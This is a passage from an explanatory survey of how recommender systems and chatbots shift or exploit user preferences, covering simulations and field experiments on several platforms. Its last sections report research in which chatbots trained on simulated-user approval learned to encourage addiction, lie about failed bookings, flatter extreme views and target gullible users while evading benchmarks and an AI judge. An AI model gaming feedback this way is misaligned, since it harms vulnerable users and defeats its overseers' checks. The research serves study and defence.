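In the earlier example of a hypothetical video service, a user's preferences are two numbers, one for pranks and one for documentaries. The user starts at (0.6, 0.8). A random feed would have moved them to (0.8, 0.6), their "natural" preferences, but the service has moved them to (1, 0). If they now choose a prank, (1, 0), it scores 1 by their current preferences, 0.6 by their initial ones and 0.8 by their natural ones. This choice adds 0.4 to the distance from the initial preferences and 0.2 to the distance from the natural ones. A documentary would score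 0 by their current preferences and 0.8 by their initial ones, for a distance of −0.8. Because the measure can be negative, it mainly detects changes that make people like what the service gives them.

### What the penalty bought

The researchers trained one recommender with reinforcement learning and another myopically, by setting $\gamma$ to 0. They then trained a second version of each with a penalty for moving users away from the safe shifts. The reward for the penalised versions was the sum of three engagement scores, judged by current, initial and natural preferences respectively.

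The table shows results for recommenders trained and evaluated with full access to the simulated users. Each score is a session total, averaged across 1,000 sessions.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
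| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but users would have been indifferent to their eventual choices under their initial preferences and would have disliked them under their natural preferences. The penalty cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised engagement as judged by users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

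Users' preferences changed even with the penalty. The first two scores in the last column are for the same items, so they would be equal if preferences had stayed the same, but the items suited users' original tastes better than their current ones. The penalised recommender kept catering to users' original tastes as those tastes changed.

A real company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model of users. A penalised recommender trained that way did nearly as well when the researchers tested it on the true simulated users. The model was less accurate at evaluating the unpenalised recommender in the second column. It estimated that recommender's engagement, measured by natural preferences, at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the problem in the recommender that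 changed users most, probably because that recommender led users into situations that were rare in the training data.

### The myopic recommender

Without a recommender that favoured particular content, most of the simulated users drifted towards 80°. The reinforcement learning recommender concentrated them near the other attractor, at 270°. The myopic recommender also pushed them towards 270°, but less strongly. Its users' choices scored 5.71 by their current preferences and 1.99 by their initial ones, a gap of 3.72. The gap for reinforcement learning was 7.57, so by this measure the myopic recommender shifted preferences about half as much.

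This system meets the effect criterion, at least if a large, unnoticed change in preferences is enough, but it tends not to meet the incentive criterion. If the simulation is a reasonable guide, an auditor who checked only for incentives would miss a large part of the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, points out that a myopic, one-step system will choose clickbait even when this later reduces users' trust in the feed. Changing the horizon is therefore not guaranteed to remove incentives to influence users.

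An earlier study by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, explains how a recommender can change people just by giving them what they like. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click changes the interest by a small amount $\delta$, and a failure to click changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction:

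$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \delta \ \text{ after a click}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \delta \ \text{ otherwise}$$

For an item with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the user clicks 62% of the time, so their interest grows by about 0.0024 per showing on average. At $\mu = 2$, they click 88% of the time and their interest grows about three times as fast. If $\mu$ starts at −0.5, their interest falls on average. A small initial difference in interest between two topics therefore tends to widen if the feed keeps showing both.

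Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders that each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. The "oracle" had exact information about the user's interests and always served the top five items. The "optimal oracle" had information about how fast each interest would grow or shrink and served the items with the fastest change, which maximised clicks in the long run. Two others learned from clicks while trying out unfamiliar items, and the last chose at random. Interests moved towards extremes under all five, fastest under the optimal oracle, second fastest under the ordinary oracle, and slowest under the random recommender.

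Comparing the two oracles separates the effect of exploiting users' changes from the effect of serving their tastes. The ordinary oracle did not factor in how its choices would change users. It still moved their interests faster than the random recommender did, because it kept showing the items each user was most likely to click. Adding a little noise to its choices sped up the drift, since this sometimes uncovered items whose appeal grew faster, but adding more noise slowed it. The best remedies in the simulation were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no item needed to appear too often. Neither oracle explored, and new items did not stop the drift under either.

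These results depend on how people respond to repetition. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If $k$ is positive, interest reinforces itself and almost always grows without limit. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level however often the item appears. Someone who gets bored of pranks after a while is closer to the second case, so a feed of pranks would not keep increasing their interest.

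### Removing the incentive

Some researchers have tried to stop recommenders from using these dynamics without specifying which preferences people ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" state if it is hard to write down a reward for it and a system could easily harm it by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective rewards a system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate state.

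Their smallest example is an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there. Pushing them therefore brings no benefit, and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it is free to respond to changes in the delicate state.

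Let $a$ be an action, $\bar a$ a default action, and $Z_a$ the delicate state that follows from $a$. An ordinary agent maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, and the path-specific agent maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

In the video service, $Z$ is the user's taste and $\bar a$ might be a random recommendation. In the earlier example, pranks won only because the user's stronger taste for them added minutes on later evenings. The path-specific score excludes those minutes because it is calculated with the taste the user would have had under the default, so the 30-minute documentary wins.

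But suppose the user would watch pranks for 31 minutes tonight. The recommender then shows pranks for an unobjectionable reason, and the user's taste for them grows anyway. The same can happen on the following evenings.

This is why the method only slowed the drift in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways of estimating the default there, and all gave similar results, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. They call such an environment unstable, meaning that even unmotivated behaviour can have bad side-effects. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They add that this could fail if the content a person finds most interesting, given their present world-view, happens to radicalise them.

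Experiments alone cannot identify how much of a score comes from effects on the delicate state, except when those effects take a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. One shortcut is to save a model of the user's current tastes and use it to score all later recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a user who later became interested in politics for their own reasons would still be shown very little political content.

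### Which preferences should judge the change

The safe shifts, the default action and the saved model are all used to compare the user with another version of that user, and the choice of version can change the result. In the circle simulation, a user who starts at 130° might drift naturally to 80°. A recommender that kept them at 130° would be perfect if judged by their initial preferences, but an item at 130° has an engagement of only 0.64 if judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally.

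*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original preferences assign −100 to each time the system shows him one, and his later preferences assign +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, roughly as engagement-based recommenders do, loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so influencing him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while the later Bob would want it always to show them, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

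Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers alone are not enough to show that he is right. They would be the same if we replaced the conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob dreads at first and later loves, and many people would welcome that change in Bob.

The paper compares eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and finds a problem with each:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Main problem |
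|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | The system can gain by making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | The person may get stuck with old preferences |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people develop further |
| Current ones, provided the system does not alter their natural development | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
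| Current ones, ignoring later steps | The system is less capable and may still have an incentive to influence |
| One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the sets the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging a recommender by its users' initial preferences protects whatever preferences they have when the developers measure them, so it is less safe than it sounds. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist by then, the policy that scores best keeps him one and pulls him back if he begins to change his mind. Measuring again later may not help, because he would ask for the same thing.

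Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would be unhappy at every step.

The penalty in the circle simulation mixes three of these standards, so a bad choice of any one matters less, but someone still has to set the weights. Kanwal and Tran instead propose limiting how far a system can move preferences from a baseline, both in any one step and in total. They accept that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so an auditor could not apply one limit to everybody. The 2024 paper expresses doubt that a definitive answer exists, but also cautious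 optimism, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose future self should count.

### More realistic users

The main limit of these studies is that the users are simulated, and the researchers chose how they would respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans made it possible to polarise their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues arranged their circle so that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning could gain from changing users. The results show that recommenders can learn to exploit such responses, and that myopic ones can change users without exploiting anything, but not how common these responses are in real people, which simulations cannot establish.

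The simulations so far assume that users never notice they are changing and see only what the recommender shows them. Simulations from 2025 and 2026 relax these assumptions. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users check every eight steps how far their opinions have moved and can click less if the drift is too large. This lets them resist, but requires them to remember what they used to think. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) trains its simulated users on records of real choices and lets them pick some items without the recommender's help. A parameter sets how often they follow its suggestions.

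Other researchers replace the equations with language models. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 simulated viewers scroll through a service that recommended only action and horror films. As they scrolled, and especially after 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. The simulation had no explicit rule that exposure increases liking, but the language model had probably read about that effect, or about people who watch a lot of horror, and could have been imitating what it had read. The researchers ask for more validation. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past experience, but it measures how varied their feeds are, not whether their tastes have changed.

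Laboratory studies can test a simulation's assumptions on people. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), volunteers rated songs after seeing whether a recommendation system predicted they would like each one. The predictions changed the ratings, and a prediction of dislike lowered them more when people trusted the system. Simulations in which users respond equally to every recommender leave out this effect of trust. People also trusted a system more when it had been more accurate, which would give an accurate recommender more influence over what its users think they like.

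## What field experiments show about real feeds

Field experiments randomly assign users of a real service to different feeds and later compare the groups. Most record what users do or how they feel about politics, and few include questions about what users want.

### A campaign against late-night viewing

From April 29 to May 6, 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a "sleep reminder" campaign. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips of under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its recommender slightly raised the reminders' scores for these users, making the clips more likely to appear in their feeds. The boost ended once a user had received one clip. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most about 0.25% of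 a treated user's daily recommendations.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of 100,000. During the campaign week, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of treated users received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on people who saw one because of the campaign must have been much larger. The researchers estimate that the reminder nearly doubled these people's late-night use. They call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

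After the campaign ended, treated users' late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Their total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Nobody seems to have wanted this result, which Luo and colleagues call an "algorithmic nudge reversal". The platform presented the campaign as a social responsibility project, and its internal purpose was to study how a change in ranking affects users and the recommender. The recommender was not instructed to counteract the campaign, but processed responses to the reminders as ordinary data about what people like. The reminders may have worked on some people. Among users who had not opened the app late at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, though this difference was only marginally significant.

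### What the recommender learned

The proposed explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign forced it to show them some. They watched, and the recommender then served them more celebrity videos and more of what celebrity fans tend to watch.

In the paper's model, $\theta$ is how much celebrity content a user wants, and $m_0$ is the recommender's estimate, which also sets how much it shows. After seeing how the user responds, the recommender forms a new estimate

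$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta$$

where $\omega$ is larger when the responses are more informative. Updating the feed has a cost, so the system does it only if $m$ differs from $m_0$ by more than a threshold $\Delta$.

Suppose that $\theta = 0.9$, $m_0 = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. Ordinary viewing reveals little about a category that the user rarely sees, so $\omega$ might be 0.2. The new estimate is 0.58, which is within $\Delta$ of 0.5, so the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.7 and the feed changes. The model measures the match between feed and user as 1 minus the squared gap between what the user wants and what the feed provides, so the match improves from 0.84 to 0.96, and the improvement remains after the bonus ends.

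The feeds did change in roughly this way. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' recommendations had a 3.9% higher share of games videos and a 2.5% higher share of anime than the control group's. The shares of books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% lower. Categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most.

The users may have changed as well as the recommender. Treated users became more likely to watch the videos they were served in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of videos within each category, but a change in the users could produce the same pattern. They note that live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not increase, so users had probably not grown more attached to the platform in general. They also argue that the effect would have faded if the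 clips had simply persuaded people to enjoy late-night viewing, but it did fade by about three quarters over eight weeks. The estimates also match a prediction that the feed would change most for users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The model cannot represent an induced preference shift because $\theta$ is fixed. Under the model, the user always liked games videos and the recommender learned this. The experiment measured only behaviour, so its results cannot confirm that account or show how many of the people who stayed up would rather have gone to bed.

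### What people click and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

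Participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. (On a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile.) The tweets it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter had found in internal tests that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

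The ranking that held people's attention was worse at giving them the political tweets they said they wanted. This gap between two measures at one moment does not show that either had changed. The researchers say it is unclear whether such rankings have lasting effects on attitudes. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

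The study also found a drawback to simply asking users what they want. When the researchers reordered the tweets by participants' stated preferences, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

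The best-known attempt to find lasting effects took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and measured the results between two weeks and three months after the start. People used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but there was no detectable change in their political attitudes or in how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

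*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists similar null results from experiments that removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts on the two platforms. It also cites experiments modelled on YouTube (Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which short exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to ordinary use. Research on YouTube itself has also weakened the popular claim that its recommendations lead people to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

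These results are evidence against large, fast changes in political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about changes in taste, because someone can come to prefer pranks to documentaries without changing their view of either party. The Meta experiments also removed the algorithm for people who had already been using it, so they could have missed an effect that happened earlier.

### Turning the algorithm on

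A later experiment on X tested that possibility by turning the algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. In summer 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

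People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions than those who stayed. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions about policies and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change.

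Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which the researchers attribute to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, would have had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts it led them to follow.

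Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a deployed feed changed what people want, because a preference is a comparative evaluation, and so is a ranking of policy issues. But the survey cannot show whether the feed changed people's priorities directly or only by changing their beliefs. People might have moved crime up their lists because posts convinced them that crime was rising.

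The evidence that the attitudes persisted is also indirect. Participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the experiment did not test whether attitudes acquired during seven weeks with the algorithm lasted after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from a different group, people who already used the algorithm and whose attitudes did not change when they were moved to a chronological feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't. The difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, though the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute.

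### Changing which posts people see

Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm running and used a browser extension to rearrange its output. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model scored each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to others'.

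The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did. Anger and sadness also changed while people scrolled, but no significant effect on emotions showed up in the later survey. The study did not measure whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that day. Nearly three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

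Stray and colleagues ran a longer version with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five alternative rankings, which made changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. Taken together, these reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The extension was still running during the final survey, so the study does not show whether the effect would last after a return to the ordinary feed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing the feed on every device might have a larger effect.

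Feelings about a party are closer to preferences than clicks are, but they are not preferences about what to see. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, measured perceptions of social norms, which are beliefs about other people and are even further from those preferences. Researchers assigned 2,000 US users to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). The engagement-based feed amplified contentious posts and worsened users' perceptions of social norms.

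### Shifts caused and shifts exploited

The table compares what these studies can show. "Exposure" means the time for which people had the altered feed.

| Study | What it measured | Exposure | Did the change last afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Behaviour | One-week campaign | Yes, late-night use for at least eight weeks |
| Milli and colleagues | Stated preferences and feelings | One survey | Not tested |
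| Meta's 2020 feed experiment | Behaviour and political attitudes | Up to three months | No change in attitudes to follow |
| YouTube-style experiments | Political attitudes | Short | Limited change to follow |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Behaviour, policy priorities and beliefs | Seven weeks | Inferred from other users |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings about the other party | One week | For a day; not tested further |
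| Stray and colleagues | Behaviour and political attitudes | Up to six months | Not tested |

There is good evidence that feeds change how much people use a service, and reasonable evidence that they can slightly change how people feel about political opponents. Evidence that feeds change political priorities comes mainly from one platform in one summer, and largely from Republicans and independents. None of these studies measured people's tastes under the same conditions before and after giving them different feeds, so they don't show whether a recommender can turn someone who enjoys documentaries into someone who prefers pranks, though it would be surprising if months of exposure never did.

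The evidence for exploitation is weaker still. Training exploits a preference shift, rather than just causing it, if the recommender learns to produce the shift because the changed users raise its score. For example, X's algorithm might make people more conservative just by showing them popular posts. This would be exploitation only if the algorithm had learned to show them some posts because more conservative users engage more.

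In the sleep campaign, the recommender learned from people's responses, and their use went up. On the researchers' account, it exploited new information about tastes that people already had. This would count as an exploited shift only if $\theta$ changed with the feed and training rewarded the recommender for changing it.

The experiments on X give little sign that engagement rewards a ranker for changing users' attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party without significantly changing reposts, likes or time spent, so a ranker trained on those measures would have learned little from the shift. The alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues increased time on X by about 0.3 minutes a day, which suggests that X's ranker had not found every way to keep people there and was even less likely to have found the subtle ones.

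According to Milli and colleagues, X's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted whether a user would engage with a particular tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. This score is myopic because it covers only the user's response to that tweet, but an outer loop of live tests between versions of the algorithm could still favour one that changes people. None of the field experiments examined that loop, because they varied what people saw, not how the recommender was trained.

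A platform could test directly for exploitation by training two recommenders on the same data, one rewarded for engagement in later weeks and one not, and randomly assigning users to them for several months. It would then give everyone the same neutral feed and compare the two groups' choices and stated preferences. If the first group's tastes had moved further, and in a direction that raised engagement, that would be strong evidence that training had exploited the shift. Outside researchers using browser extensions cannot run this test because they can rearrange a feed but not retrain the system that produces it.

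## A language model trained on simulated users' approval

Outside researchers cannot retrain a platform's recommender, but they can train a language model whose parameters are public and observe what it learns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage addictions, lie about bookings and agree with extreme political views, because such replies scored well. When only 2% of the users in one setting rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to those users and to treat the rest normally.

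The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to be safe and released in 2024. It is far weaker than the assistants of 2026, so the results are evidence about models from around 2024.

Developers have usually paid people to compare a model's answers. Users' ratings are free, arrive continuously, and let a company tailor its product to each person. They also come from the person in the conversation, and the model may have a good deal of information about that person, whereas it normally has none about a paid rater.

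### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers built four settings and chose them because they expected trouble there.

| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling and hopes for permission to continue | Support for the harmful choice | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To lie, or to steer the user away from booking |
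| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never saw the same one twice in training. In the therapy setting, each situation included the kind of notes an app might keep about a returning user, such as their job, history and character. The scored part of a conversation lasted one or two turns.

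### What earned a thumbs-up

Training repeated the same cycle:

1. The chatbot replied to a fresh batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. In a batch of 160, that meant ten of each.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely.

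KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only good and bad examples, whereas the usual methods need two answers to the same question. For step 2, the researchers used the probability $P(k)$ that the second model gave to each rating $k$, and took the average:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

They had tried asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly, but the models were very bad at giving sparse feedback.

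The ratings depended heavily on what the researchers told the second model about the user. They told it that a vulnerable user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The researchers therefore assumed that some people reward bad advice, and tested whether a safety-trained model would learn to supply it.

### What the models learned

Williams and colleagues define "feedback gaming" as getting good feedback in ways that do not serve the user, and call users "gameable" if harmful behaviour can win good feedback from them. When every user was gameable, feedback gaming appeared in all four settings within a few training cycles and grew more extreme as training went on. Before training, the model had almost always behaved well, apart from some bad advice and a good deal of political flattery. The researchers saw the same pattern in three versions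 of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method, in which the model only imitated the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

Training had no example of a harmful reply to copy, so the model could find these behaviours only by chance. Each round of training favoured whichever of the model's own replies came slightly closer to the rewarded behaviour, and the next round did the same with the updated model.

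The booking assistant learned several ways to avoid admitting an error. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Other times it ignored the error and asked for more details, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was easier because the assistant had been told in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned it. But the model had the same instructions before training, when it rarely lied.

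### Singling out one user in fifty

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants bad advice, so the researchers mixed in users who rated replies highly for discouraging the harmful choice. The notes described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else suitable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

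Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds for any one user are 1 to 49, so the model needs a cue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The notes provided such a cue because they made it almost certain which kind of user was writing.

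Some of the follow-up experiments made the cue weaker or stranger, with half the users gameable:

- The researchers removed the notes and made the users' messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had one turn, but not when it had two.
- Both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could learn the difference only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
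- The only difference was a favourite colour. Gameable users liked red, and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people.

The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first. The colour experiment also shows that a model can target vulnerable people without understanding what makes them vulnerable, because it only needs a cue that correlates with favourable ratings.

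### Why averages and benchmarks missed it

If a chatbot harms every gameable user and nobody else, and 2% of users are gameable, then 98% of its conversations are fine. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$), and otherwise would probably see only one or two. Average approval would not reveal the harm either, because both groups like their replies.

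Standard tests can do worse than a random sample, because their questions may not contain the cue. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The second checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. Training on gameable users often left the scores on these tests unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

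The harmful behaviour also appeared outside the training settings. The model trained to give bad advice, for example, lied consistently about bookings in tests designed to detect something else. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, although no attacker had planted this one.

Reading conversations like those in training works better when the harm is obvious, but usually only the developer has those conversations. More recent experiments, such as those with human participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, test for manipulation directly, and Google used an earlier version of them to report on Gemini 3 Pro. Even these tests could miss a model that manipulates only 2% of users, unless they included enough of those users and the cues the model responds to.

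### Safety data and a judge

The researchers tried two ways to prevent feedback gaming. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every training cycle. This did little to reduce harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other approach was to use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

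The filtering failed for different reasons across settings. In therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and those it missed were much milder, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases. In booking and advice, the judge missed many of the harmful conversations. The filtered booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The judge let this through even though the researchers had told it that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users may never find out why they were talked out of a trip, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they reached the airport.

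A later approach changes when people give their rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shopping assistant that had full details of three products and a customer who did not. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but steadily lowered the value of what customers bought, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. Simulating the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating made the assistant more truthful and its advice more useful, and participants in an online study made better choices with it.

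Hindsight feedback helps when the outcome shows that the advice was bad. It would help less in the therapy setting if a user still wanted approval a month later. It could also reward a system for changing someone's preferences, since a person who had come to like the outcome would rate it highly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists two other recent kinds of remedy: training rewards that target deception, and signals from a model's self-monitoring.

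### What the models wrote before answering

Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users, 10% of whom were gameable. After training, they gave it a private "scratchpad" and told it to plan its answer there before replying, which it had not done during training. It had to state its goal, explain why it had that goal, and keep asking why until it reached what it called the root of its motivation.

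One simulated user had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid of falling asleep at work. The two versions of his case differed only in how the notes described him. In one, they described him as dependent on the chatbot, and the scratchpad contained a plan to endorse a small dose and to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". In the other, they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, and the plan was to warn him about relapse and suggest alternatives.

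Most of the harmful plans cited the user's own good as a reason. Many also included deceiving or manipulating the user for that purpose, and a few mentioned only control or exploitation. Writing out reasons almost never led the model to better advice. In one test, the notes described thousands of doctors as certain that the drug would kill this user, who had never taken it. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In some of the others it dismissed the doctors, and in one it misread the notes as meaning that he would die without the drug.

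The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for conclusions they already favour. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model to behave in ways that conflicted with instructions it was given later, and found that motivated reasoning increased over training in all five settings they tried.

These traces show that the training changed what the model wrote about its reasons as well as what it told users. They are weaker evidence about what produced the replies, because other research has found that written reasoning can differ from the process behind an answer, and because the instructions here practically required the model to state a motive. Whether such plans amount to an intention to manipulate is a separate question.

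### Approval without a change in preferences

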